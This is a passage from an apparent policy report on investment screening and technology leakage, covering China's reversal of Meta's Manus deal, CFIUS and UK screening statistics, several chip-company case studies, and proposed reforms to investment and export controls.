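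That is weak evidence. *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026) reproduces the Chinese text, which can mean either "the foreign acquisition of the Manus project" or "the project of a foreign company acquiring Manus". Xinhua's English version uses "the Manus acquisition project", which is closer to the second meaning. "Project" may just be an official term for the deal.

China could also argue that the technology needed an export licence before it left the country. Zhou thinks this was a serious concern. However, Morgan Lewis points out that China's list of controlled technologies had no specific entry for language models, generative AI or agents. If the technology was not on the list, Manus probably needed no licence to move it. Draft controls would now help to fill this gap in the list.

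The broadest explanation is that the engineers gained their experience in China. State media commentary stressed that a Chinese team had developed Manus with Chinese resources. If that is enough, China could claim a say in the sale of almost any company whose founders trained there. Trivium China's *Beijing pulls a new lever* (2026) notes that the explanation China chooses will determine how many other relocated start-ups the precedent covers. Because officials gave no reasons, they can still use any of these explanations, and founders who have already moved cannot tell which facts matter.

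The choice of law is easier to explain. O'Melveny says that export and data rules would not have let officials undo a change of ownership. A merger review would have taken longer, and the competition authority would have had to publish its reasons.

### Why Meta complied

China could not directly seize a company in Singapore from an owner in California. Morgan Lewis argues that China's power over a deal depends on the ties the parties still have with the country. Meta had a lot to lose, since it sells advertising to Chinese companies looking for customers abroad. The founders also had personal ties to China, and two executives had reportedly been told to stay there.

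*China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta did not contest the order. The case shows that China can undo a foreign sale when the buyer has business in China and chooses to comply. It is weak evidence of what would happen if the buyer had no business there and the founders had all left.

### Who owns Manus now?

Manus's exact ownership is unclear. In June 2026 its early investors were planning to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Nikkei Asia reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent and two venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG (HongShan, formerly Sequoia's Chinese business), would buy Meta's shares, and that Tencent would become the largest shareholder. A person familiar with the deal told a Chinese news outlet that regulators had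 led the change and that Tencent would remain an outside investor with a minority stake.

On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founding team. On 8 October its parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. AsiaOne lists Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as existing investors but does not give the size of their stakes.

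Manus had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta paid. At that price, $500 million would buy about an eighth of the company, split among at least five investors. Tencent is therefore probably still the largest shareholder, but neither company seems to have confirmed this. Benchmark does not appear in the reports of the buyback or the new round.

Manus has also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would help it prepare for a Hong Kong stock listing. It plans to hire in China as well as abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). The order has brought Manus closer to China than it was before the sale, when it was a Singapore company that had an American lead investor and was leaving China.

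### What the separation restored

Under the Chinese measures, the parties to a prohibited deal must restore the situation that existed before the investment. The table shows how far Meta and Manus did so.

| Part of the business | What happened | Did it return to how it was? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Earlier investors reportedly bought them from Meta for about what Meta had paid | Largely, although Benchmark's position is unknown |
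| Access to each other's systems | Meta put up a barrier at the start of June 2026 | Yes for later access, but not for what staff had already seen |
| Users' data | Manus deleted some accounts and work dating from Meta's ownership | Partly; users could save copies and restore them |
| Meta's internal projects that used Manus | Meta told staff to move them to its own systems | No |
| Manus's source code | No public account says what Meta received or deleted | Unknown |
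| Know-how | Staff had worked under one owner for about five months | No |

The barrier stopped Manus's staff from using Meta's internal data systems and Meta's staff from using Manus for internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that an internal memo told Meta's employees to start no new work on Manus and to move existing projects elsewhere. Those projects were probably things employees had made with the agent, such as research or internal tools. The memo is not evidence that Meta copied the agent's source code.

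Other evidence suggests that some technical knowledge stayed with Meta. *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened* (Ren, 2026) reports that Meta had already built Manus into some of its own tools by late April. Connecting the products would normally have required engineers to understand how Manus worked, though not necessarily to read all its code. Neither company has said publicly whether Meta deleted the code it had received or whether anyone outside checked. Canada, by contrast, required an independent monitor for TikTok's data controls.

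Manus' *Service Change Overview* says that the company would delete some users' data on 23 and 24 August to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions". For users who had joined before the sale, it would delete only work created or updated since 29 December. It would delete later accounts completely. Affected users had 12 days to download their data and could upload it again from 25 August.

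The same customer files could therefore return to Manus two days after it deleted them. The process may have satisfied a legal requirement that Manus not keep data it had gathered under Meta's ownership, but it included no step to undo what either company had learned from the data. The notice covers only Manus's own service and does not mention any copies Meta might have held.

Know-how probably moved in both directions. Meta's engineers could learn how Manus divides tasks and recovers from errors, while Manus's staff could use some of Meta's internal systems until June. Manus's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million at the time of the sale to between $400 million and $500 million by June, helped by Meta's advertising system, according to 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). The investors who bought Manus back at about the original price therefore got a much larger business.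 Fully restoring the earlier situation would have meant reversing that growth, which Chinese officials had no reason to do.

### When does a relocated company stop being Chinese?

The American and Chinese governments applied different tests to the same company at different times. Treasury had to decide whether Manus was a covered foreign person when Benchmark invested in the spring of 2025. The parent was registered outside China, but most of the engineers were probably still there, so its Chinese business may well have accounted for most of its spending. That could have been enough to make Manus a covered foreign person under Part 850.

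Treasury also had to show that Manus was developing a listed kind of AI. Treasury's tests of purpose and computing power are better suited to companies that train models than to those that build agents on top of them. An investment in Manus, one of the best-known Chinese AI products of 2025, could arguably have escaped even the duty to notify.

The move made the American case even harder. Once its headquarters, staff and customers were outside China, Manus could argue that it no longer had the necessary tie to the country. Rhodium sees the proposed principal-place-of-business test as a response to Manus.

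China's approach depended on where Manus's engineers wrote the first version of its product. A company can change its address, staff and owners, but it cannot change where its product began, so the approach is hard to evade. It is also hard to apply fairly over time. It is unclear from the order whether Manus's Chinese origin would still have mattered if the company had stayed in Singapore for ten years, replaced most of its engineers and rewritten all its code.

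Morgan Lewis warns that the two approaches could reinforce each other. If China can undo the sale of a relocated company, American officials might conclude that the company never really left China. This argument is somewhat plausible as a prediction of how officials will think, but it is weaker as a reading of Part 850, whose tests do not include a foreign government's claim of authority over a company.

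The US government did not defend the sale. Geopolitechs reported that neither the White House nor the relevant agencies had issued a statement about the Chinese order, perhaps because some American officials had also disliked the deal.

### Beijing's security case

China has never published an official explanation, but lawyers and researchers quoted in state media have described its likely concerns. Shen listed three risks: foreign control of important algorithms, the transfer of skills when the research team moved, and the use of sensitive data from China. Commentators added that a security review can weigh these risks together, while export and data rules deal with each separately.

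The concern about skills is the most convincing. Meta said it wanted Manus's staff, and a team that has built one successful agent can help its new owner build others. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, also argued that more companies would copy Manus if officials let the sale stand. In what critics call "Singapore-washing", start-ups could use Chinese engineers and infrastructure to develop a product, then move to Singapore and sell it to an American company.

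The concerns about technology and data are harder to assess. Manus depended on other companies' models and had stopped serving Chinese users, although it may have kept data from earlier work. Its technology also soon had competition from OpenClaw, a freely available agent that became popular within months. OpenAI gained the experience of OpenClaw's creator by hiring him, without the kind of company purchase that had brought Manus under review.

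### The warning to founders and investors

Deng reported in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* that the planning agency's spokesman, Li Chao, denied that China had ever told its technology companies to refuse foreign investment. State media also said that companies could still expand and raise money abroad if they respected the rules. But without published reasons for blocking the deal, founders cannot easily tell what the rules allow.

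O'Melveny expects the order to discourage foreign deals with companies of Chinese origin, wherever they are now based. Investors fund start-ups partly because a large company may later buy them, and the order makes large foreign buyers less dependable. Minority investors are especially exposed because they can lose a profitable sale despite having little control over how the company dealt with regulators.

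Trivium warns that if moving a successful company out of China can bring an order like this one, ambitious engineers may leave before they start a company. China would then lose the early research as well as the eventual sale. But Trivium also asks what would stop a more important company, such as DeepSeek, from leaving if officials had let Manus go.

Manus's recovery suggests that the damage to a company can be small. It kept its founders and raised more than $500 million within six months of the order. But Manus was already famous and growing quickly, and Tencent was available to buy it. A less successful start-up might not find anyone to replace a foreign buyer. Funding figures for Chinese start-ups also will not show how many founders responded to the order by setting up their first office in Singapore or California rather than in China.

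## When a review catches a deal, does the technology stay put?

Screening is most likely to keep technology in place when officials stop a purchase before it closes. In 2022 Britain blocked the sale of the chip software company Pulsic before the buyer owned any of it. Removing an investor that already owns a company can take years. The Chinese company Suirui controlled Jupiter Systems for more than six years before an American court ended its control, and the public record does not show what Suirui's staff had learned by then.

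These cases help in judging how much the gaps matter. If technology also leaks out of deals that officials review, extending the law to cover new laboratories, licences and hired teams would achieve less than it might seem.

### The latest American and British figures

| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 | 1,324 |
| In-depth reviews | 114 | 60 |
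| Conditions | 25 notices | 8 final orders |
| Blocked or undone | 2 presidential orders | 1 final order |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because British law makes many more filings compulsory and applies to British buyers too. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 1,135 compulsory British filings. The law firm Bristows reports that officials called in 54 deals that the parties had notified and six found through market monitoring. White & Case's *UK FDI* counts only four that nobody had notified on any basis, so the two firms may be treating late filings differently.

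The American figure for conditions covers 25 notices, but only 15 were for deals that CFIUS cleared under a mitigation agreement. Most of the others involved temporary protections or deals that the parties abandoned.

CFIUS received 17 notices in 2025 about makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, up from four in 2024. It does not publish a figure for AI. It classifies notices by standard industry code, so a model developer could appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research, along with hundreds of companies unrelated to AI.

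### Why the figures are a poor measure of success

By law, CFIUS must normally keep even the existence of a filing secret. Outsiders therefore have to rely on totals, which repeat filings distort. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 full notices in 2025 and filed again in 51 of those cases, usually to gain time to consider the committee's terms. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country. But when CFIUS counted each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest, so several Chinese deals had evidently gone through more than one round.

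The public cannot tell whether any of the seven deals abandoned over security concerns involved a chip designer, or what the buyers had already seen. Buyers normally inspect a company before they agree on a price. At an AI firm, this could include reviewing test results and product plans and interviewing senior engineers, so a buyer might learn something useful from a deal that never closes.

British ministers must publish a notice when they make a final order, but the law does not require them to publish anything about a deal before then, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). If the parties drop a deal after officials call it in, the public may never learn of it.

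UK final orders fell from 17 to nine in a year. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests the government may be becoming more selective. Buyers may also have learned which deals to avoid, or officials may have missed some. Finding out whether technology stayed where it was requires looking at individual cases.

### Cerebras and its largest customer

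G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, already owned a small stake in the American AI chip maker Cerebras when it agreed in 2024 to buy another $335 million of shares. Some American officials and members of Congress distrusted G42 because of its earlier links with Chinese companies such as Huawei.

Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS, then changed the agreement so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. Cerebras argued that the change took the purchase outside the committee's jurisdiction. The review still delayed Cerebras's planned stock market listing. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the deal.

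Non-voting shares reduce an investor's control, but they do not by themselves limit its access to technology. An investor without a vote can still have an observer on the board or a right to technical information, and either would make a stake in a chip designer reviewable. Neither company has published enough of the terms to show exactly what G42 gave up.

G42 probably had more influence over Cerebras as a customer than as a shareholder. It provided 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and the two companies had built AI supercomputers in California and trained an Arabic language model together. A customer of that size can ask for new features, hear about future products and get help from the supplier's best engineers whatever class of shares it holds, so changing G42's shares did not remove this influence.

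That does not mean G42 obtained Cerebras's chip design files. A customer can run a supercomputer for years without seeing them, and Cerebras had good commercial reasons to keep them secret. The United States also controlled exports of the machines Cerebras wanted to send to the Emirates. Export licences probably did more than the non-voting shares to limit what G42 could take there.

### Rain, Pulsic and FTDI

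Rain AI, a start-up in San Francisco, was designing chips that imitate some features of the brain to use less energy. In February 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review, and that Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, had bought them.

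Prosperity7 was therefore a shareholder for up to 21 months. Its rights during that time are not public, and it may have received little more than financial reports. But lead investors in start-ups often get a board seat, and directors of a small chip company may well hear which designs worked and which failed. The sale ended whatever access the fund had, but the fund kept anything it had already learned.

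Pulsic, in Bristol, makes software for laying out the circuits on a chip. On 17 August 2022 British ministers blocked its sale to Super Orange, a Hong Kong company. They said the software could help someone build advanced chips for military as well as civilian use. As with the Manchester licence, ministers acted before the transfer, so the source code and staff stayed where they were. But the order was about ownership, and Pulsic could still license its software to customers abroad, subject to export controls.

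The Glasgow company FTDI designs chips that connect devices to computers through USB ports. A Chinese-owned holding company bought 80.2 percent of it in December 2021, a few weeks before the National Security and Investment Act came fully into force. On 5 November 2024, ministers used their power to act on earlier deals and ordered the owner to sell its whole stake. They were worried that British chip technology could be used in ways that harmed national security, and that the owner could disrupt critical infrastructure. The owner challenged the order in the High Court.

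By the date of the order, the majority owner had controlled FTDI for almost three years. A majority owner can choose the directors and ask managers for almost any document. If it had wanted copies of FTDI's designs, it had plenty of time to get them.

### Suirui's six years at Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems, a California company, makes hardware and software that combine many video feeds on a wall of screens. American military and intelligence agencies use its products in control rooms. Suirui bought the company from Foxconn on 28 February 2020 and did not tell CFIUS.

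Four years later, in March 2024, the committee asked for a filing. The companies filed in October, but CFIUS rejected the notice in January 2025 because they had answered its questions late. The companies then refused to file again, according to the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026). Treasury opened a review itself in April, and on 8 July President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days.

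Officials extended the deadline twice. Suirui missed the final date, 3 February 2026, and six days later the Justice Department sued Suirui and Jupiter. The lawsuit was the department's first to enforce a presidential order under the CFIUS statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

The order had required Suirui's staff to stop using certain confidential information at Jupiter immediately, unless CFIUS approved. Officials held weekly meetings with the companies and visited Jupiter's site to check that Suirui stayed away from sensitive assets. The government still told the court that these measures were not enough, because Suirui could compromise the products while it ran Jupiter.

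Suirui and Jupiter replied that six years had passed without any evidence that Suirui had harmed national security. They also said CFIUS had violated their right to a fair process by giving them only a summary of its evidence. On 26 May 2026 the judge rejected both arguments and placed Jupiter under a receiver, a manager who answers to the court. She did not require proof of misconduct, because she accepted that the danger came from Suirui's control itself. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) explains that monitoring, reports and extra time would all have left Suirui in charge.

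The companies appealed, and the judge refused to suspend the receivership in the meantime. Jupiter Systems (2026) told its customers that the receiver, Bradley Sharp, had taken over its daily operations. Suirui kept its shares but lost the power to direct Jupiter.

The receiver reported on 17 June that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July. In August, The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) described the dispute as ongoing and the company as close to bankruptcy. Freshfields thinks the failure to sell voluntarily probably made Jupiter's finances worse.

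Running out of money during a forced sale would be a serious problem for an AI firm. The 40-person firm's engineers would look for other jobs, and a foreign competitor could hire them without needing approval, so the government would have lost the team even though it had removed the owner it objected to.

The slow pace may not be typical. Loyaan Egal, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent, The Wire China* (2026), says the first case is rarely the quickest. Later owners also now know that a court will take a company away from them, so they have a reason to sell sooner. But a precedent about enforcement does not shorten the wait before CFIUS asks for a filing, which was four years in this case.

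### Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, for cars and other products. It does not design AI chips, but its dispute with its Chinese owner, Wingtech, tests whether legal authority over a parent company brings control of that company's operations abroad.

Wingtech bought Nexperia in stages between 2018 and 2020, for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Netherlands had no general investment screening law at the time. In September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for protecting essential supplies, because it was worried about how Wingtech was running Nexperia and about Europe's supply of chips. The order let the economics minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions.

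In October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia. It also gave an independent administrator almost all of Wingtech's votes.

These measures settled who was in charge in the Netherlands. But about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that assembled and tested the chips. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations in early October, and foreign carmakers began to run short of parts. Later that month the Dutch headquarters stopped supplying the plant with wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, after China began allowing exports again, but the court's measures stayed in force.

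The Chinese business started looking for other wafer suppliers before the end of 2025. In September 2026 its head said it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain inside China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch company, meanwhile, had received no substantive reply to its requests for its Chinese subsidiaries' financial information, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

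Both sides have since gone to court in their own countries. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. By August the court had frozen about $315 million of assets and Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries.

In November Nexperia brought a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of Nexperia's own Chinese companies. Nexperia alleges that they set up a competing supply chain that disrupted its business (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and the amount claimed (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction to protect its intellectual property, but only within the European Union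 (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, withdraw claims from the Chinese lawsuit and not enforce a new Chinese court order. Wingtech could have to pay up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

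The officials appointed by the Dutch court will now ask investors whether they want a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny that they plan to divide the company.

Dutch authority over the parent took decisions in Europe away from Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. But it has not given the Dutch managers control of the plant in Dongguan. As at Arm China, the people on site could ignore a board backed by another country's law.

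If an AI chip designer had a laboratory in China, the engineers there could find it much harder to replace an advanced chip factory than Nexperia's Chinese business found it to replace a supplier of ordinary wafers. But Nexperia's managers could at least stop sending wafers. If the Chinese laboratory already had the chip design files, the parent could close the laboratory's accounts on the company network but could not make it delete its copies.

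### Speed, reversibility and monitoring

The table compares how long each investor had before officials acted. "Possible access" means the access an investor's position could have allowed, since there is no public evidence that any of these investors copied design files.

| Company and investor | Investment | Intervention | Possible access before then | Remedy and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, G42 | Agreed in 2024, on top of an earlier stake | Review in 2024–25 | Product plans and technical support, as the main customer | Non-voting shares; CFIUS cleared the deal |
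| Rain, Prosperity7 | February 2022 | By November 2023 | Whatever a lead investor's rights allowed | Forced sale; an American fund bought the shares |
| Pulsic, Super Orange | Never completed | August 2022 | What it saw during negotiations | Ministers blocked the purchase |
| FTDI, Chinese-owned holding company | December 2021 | November 2024 | Anything a majority owner could request | Order to sell; the owner went to court |
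| Jupiter, Suirui | February 2020 | Order in July 2025, receiver in May 2026 | Anything the owner could request, until the order limited access | Order to sell, then a receiver; unsold and nearly bankrupt in August 2026 |
| Nexperia, Wingtech | 2018–2020 | September and October 2025 | Full ownership for about five years | Dutch administrator holds the votes; Chinese operations work separately |

Official measures of speed usually start too late. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 45 days over notices it settled in the first stage and 83 days over those it investigated, not counting days when a lack of government funding stopped the clock. British officials took an average of 11 working days just to accept a notification, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), and then had 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in. These times are reasonable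 for a deal awaiting approval, but for one that has already closed, the useful measure is how long the investor has access. Suirui had it for 64 months if the order ended its access to sensitive information, and for almost 75 if only the receiver did.

How much speed helps depends on what the investor wants. The 40-person firm's model has 30 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes if each uses two bytes:

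(30 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 2 bytes = 60 gigabytes

An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send that file in eight minutes. Cutting the delay before an intervention from five years to five months would therefore not stop an owner determined to copy a finished model. It would do much more to limit the transfer of know-how, because engineers must work together for months to pass on how they test a chip or rescue a failed training run.

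A forced sale can work well for physical assets. In November 2022 Britain ordered Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Newport, Wales, that it had taken over the year before. The American company Vishay bought the factory in 2024, including its buildings and machines. A forced sale recovers much less when a company's value lies in files and experience, as the separation of Manus from Meta showed.

Late remedies can still help. Chip designs and models go out of date quickly, so an investor who loses access in 2025 may hold something few customers want by 2027. A sale also ends the owner's chance to sabotage products, which was the main concern at Jupiter. An owner who copied Jupiter's source code in 2020 would still have it after a sale, but could no longer use its ownership to send compromised software to the military.

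Remedies for share purchases vary in what they protect. Blocking a deal before it closes protects both files and know-how, except for what the buyer learned in negotiations. Non-voting shares limit the investor's influence but protect technology only if the investor also gives up access to information. A forced sale mainly protects future work. A receiver can protect future work during a long lawsuit, at some risk to the business. Canada's closure orders can also stop a company's work in Canada, but they leave nobody to continue it.

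Conditions that let an investor stay depend on monitoring. American agreements can require a company to separate its computer networks, limit who sees certain designs, pay for outside audits or get approval before the investor's staff visit. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits that year, or about one for every six. The agencies had made 79 visits in 2024, when CFIUS also imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

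The fall in visits may be partly due to the government shutdown that autumn. Visits are also only one method of monitoring, and a good outside auditor who reads the access records every month could learn more than an official who visits once a year. Britain sets similar conditions. Some of its eight conditional orders in 2025–26 required information security controls or restricted transfers of intellectual property and data, according to the law firm Katten.

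Neither government publishes the information that would show whether such conditions work. A useful record would include who opened the chip design files and model weights, how much data left the company's network, which engineers moved to the investor, and whether an independent examiner checked its computers after a sale. Some of this may exist in confidential files. Publishing all of it could expose trade secrets or reveal how officials detect violations, but publishing only total breaches and confirmed losses would be much less risky.

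The absence of reported theft in these cases is therefore weak evidence either way about whether anyone copied the technology. Prosperity7 may have wanted only a financial return from Rain, and FTDI's owner may have left the company's designs in Glasgow. Even in the Jupiter case, which the government had to defend in open court, the judge could decide on a receiver without finding out what Suirui's staff had opened or copied since 2020.

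## Would broader screening or export controls close the gaps, and at what cost?

Broader laws could cover the new subsidiary, the licence and the transfer of most files in the 40-person example, but none of the main proposals would control what the firm's engineers already know. The table applies four possible reforms to an American version of the firm, with a Chinese company as the investor.

| Reform | What it would newly cover | What officials would need to know | Who would bear most of the cost |
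|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS power over greenfield investment, limited to named countries and technologies | The new subsidiary, if it works on a listed technology | Who ultimately owns it, what its engineers do and when their work changes | The foreign parent and the local people it would have hired |
| Review of technology contracts | The licence and any training that comes with it | The terms, the licensee's owners and the files and help promised | The firm, and other companies that must check whether the rule covers their licences |
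| Disclosure of ultimate owners and foreign research teams | No plan directly, but it would help officials find hidden buyers, subsidiaries and teams | Who owns the company, approves hiring and can open design files | Every company that has to report, most of them harmless |
| Wider export controls | Controlled files that leave the country under any of the plans | A precise definition of the technology and evidence of a transfer | Exporters, their foreign staff and their customers abroad |

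### A limited power over new laboratories

In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Swift and Soh (2026) argue that a laboratory that a foreign company builds can pose the same risk as one it buys. They want Congress to let CFIUS review greenfield investments near sensitive government sites, in sectors where filing is already mandatory, or by investors connected to adversary countries or other non-market economies.

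*Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, submitted in the same consultation by the technology policy institute ITIF, also objects that CFIUS cannot block new establishments. It argues that letting companies such as Baidu and Huawei do research in the United States "amounts to helping Beijing innovate against Washington".

The effect of FDD's proposal would depend on whether Congress required both a link to an adversary country and work in a listed sector, or only one of them. If either were enough, CFIUS could review a Chinese-owned restaurant or a Japanese-owned chip laboratory. Requiring both would be much easier to defend, since CFIUS could then review a Chinese-owned chip laboratory but not the restaurant or the Japanese-owned laboratory.

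Even the narrower version would probably miss a laboratory that trained general-purpose models, because the compulsory filing rules largely leave out developers of such models. Congress would have to name model development separately. It would also have to decide when a review could take place, since a new subsidiary may begin as an empty office with no technology. Congress could borrow from the outbound investment rules, which can cover an existing Chinese subsidiary that expands into a new listed activity. A similar inbound rule could require notice when a Chinese-owned laboratory opens, and again when it starts designing AI chips or training models.

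The British law that Swift and Soh cite is a weak precedent for their proposal. By their own account, Britain can review the formation of a company when it involves a change of control over an existing asset. A laboratory that brought new money and hired its own staff might not be subject to review. The Australian and Canadian powers to review new businesses are closer to what they propose.

The main objection is that a vague power would also deter friendly investors. In the Atlantic Council's *Investment screening reform may stifle international investment in US*, the trade specialist Alex Mills notes that President Trump's 2025 investment memorandum promised to cover greenfield projects without defining them. A company that builds a laboratory commits money for years, and CFIUS can review an unfiled deal at any time. If it gained broad power over greenfield projects on the same terms, a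 German investor might reasonably choose to build elsewhere.

Naming the countries would answer much of this objection, but officials would still have to decide which investors counted as coming from them. CSIS describes one German pharmaceutical company's purchase of another, which CFIUS flagged because the target had American operations and the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. A California laboratory could likewise have a German parent with a Chinese owner, so officials would need reliable ownership information to use a country-based power.

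The security benefit would also have limits. If CFIUS blocked the laboratory, the Chinese parent could open it in a country with no such review or hire some of the engineers to work remotely. But recruiting a whole Californian team would be harder that way, especially if many engineers did not want to move.

### Reviewing licences and joint ventures

ITIF is also concerned that China can obtain American technology by making a joint venture a condition of selling or producing there. It wants these ventures to require CFIUS approval, but only if at least the European Union, Japan and South Korea adopt similar rules. Otherwise, it argues, American companies would lose sales to foreign competitors.

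This argument is persuasive when competitors can offer much the same technology, but less so for a deal like AMD's in 2016, because very few companies had the rights and experience to license a modern x86 processor. A veto might have slowed the Chinese venture even if no ally had joined in. The argument is much stronger for the 40-person firm's model, because many developers already publish models of that size.

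Contract review would add the most where export controls are weak, as they are for training code and for instruction in how to run a training job. They are also weak when a firm licenses its designs to a Chinese-owned company in California, because the firm could hand them over without sending them abroad. The licensee would still need an export licence to send them to Shanghai, but officials might have difficulty detecting the transfer.

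The cost would depend on how many other contracts the rule covered. Existing investment rules give some idea of how broad that coverage might be. Stephen Heifetz, a CFIUS lawyer, and Andrew Grotto, a Stanford researcher and former White House official, estimate that the committee has jurisdiction over more than 10,000 transactions a year. It reviews 300 to 500 of them and intervenes in a few dozen.

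Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, divide the costs of screening into three layers: working out whether to file, going through a review and complying with any conditions. They think the first layer probably costs the most in total, because it affects thousands of deals that CFIUS never reviews. A rule on technology contracts could have the same effect. Even if officials blocked only ten licences a year, thousands of companies might have to pay lawyers to check theirs.

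Congress could reduce this burden by revising the clause it dropped from FIRRMA. The revised clause could apply only when a licensee linked to a named country receives chip designs or training code along with help in using them. That would cover a full technology transfer to the Chinese company but exclude an ordinary software licence. It would also exclude the firm's finished weights if the firm supplied them without training code or support.

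Another option is to keep notification voluntary, as Britain does for licences. One practitioner consulted by Heifetz and Grotto proposed something similar for investments, in which no filings would be compulsory and CFIUS would have unlimited discretion to review any transaction involving a foreign person. This would save a lot of paperwork, but it would make detection harder and worsen the uncertainty that concerns the Atlantic Council. With a deadline for calling in deals, such as Britain's usual five-year limit, companies would at least know when that uncertainty ends.

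### Who owns the company, and who runs the research?

Swift and Soh think CFIUS's fundamental problem is that it often cannot tell who is investing, not that it takes too long. They give the example of Canyon Bridge, which set up in California in 2016 and registered in Delaware, but used Chinese state money for its $1.3 billion offer for the chip company Lattice. Canyon Bridge at first planned to avoid a CFIUS review by presenting itself as an American buyer, they write, but Lattice and its lawyers persuaded it to file.

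In another example, the Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA in 2015. Wright insured American intelligence officials and held their personal information. CFIUS examined the purchase only after it had closed.

Their main remedy is full enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed to make companies tell the government who ultimately owns or controls them. They say the Treasury's implementing rule exempts more than 99 percent of the companies Congress meant to cover. More than 2 million corporations and limited liability companies are formed in the United States each year, so CFIUS cannot investigate each one itself.

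Disclosure would help officials find unreported deals, but it would not give them power over deals the law excludes. Futurewei's ownership was public for years, but CFIUS had no power to review its laboratory. AMD says it briefed several agencies before it licensed its processors. A better ownership register would have changed little in either case.

It could also give officials false reassurance. As the Availink case in Taiwan showed, the people who run a company may not be the ones who own it. ITIF's proposal would handle this better by making Chinese-origin companies in strategically important industries report who controls their operations, as well as their owners, minority stakes, joint ventures, offshore subsidiaries and rights to transfer intellectual property.

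On a useful form, AI research teams would state who approves their hiring, who pays them and who can open their chip design files or model weights. Investigators would learn more from those answers than from the parent company's address. The people behind a hidden office might lie, as the nominal owner of Wandian probably would have done. But investigators could check the answers against tax and payroll records, and a false answer could be an offence in itself.

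The reporting requirement should probably start at a certain number of technical staff. A Chinese company with 30 engineers in one Californian office would have to report them, while a company with a single engineer working from home would not. This would leave a gap, but closing it would mean registering individual jobs, most of them harmless.

ITIF would also have CFIUS build a registry of every Chinese-origin company in the United States. Companies that refused to disclose the required information could not do business there. But "Chinese-origin" is hard to define, and it would have been unclear whether Manus qualified when Meta bought it. A test based on founders' backgrounds would also include American companies started by Chinese immigrants, and could push talented engineers to leave. A test based on current ownership and control would be fairer and more relevant to whether someone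 in China can direct the work.

CSIS notes that AI could scan public and commercial records for links between investors and companies, which might reduce the number of forms. Officials could use such a tool to help decide which companies to examine first. They would still have to check its results before acting, because it would sometimes make mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name.

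### The case for a narrower and faster CFIUS

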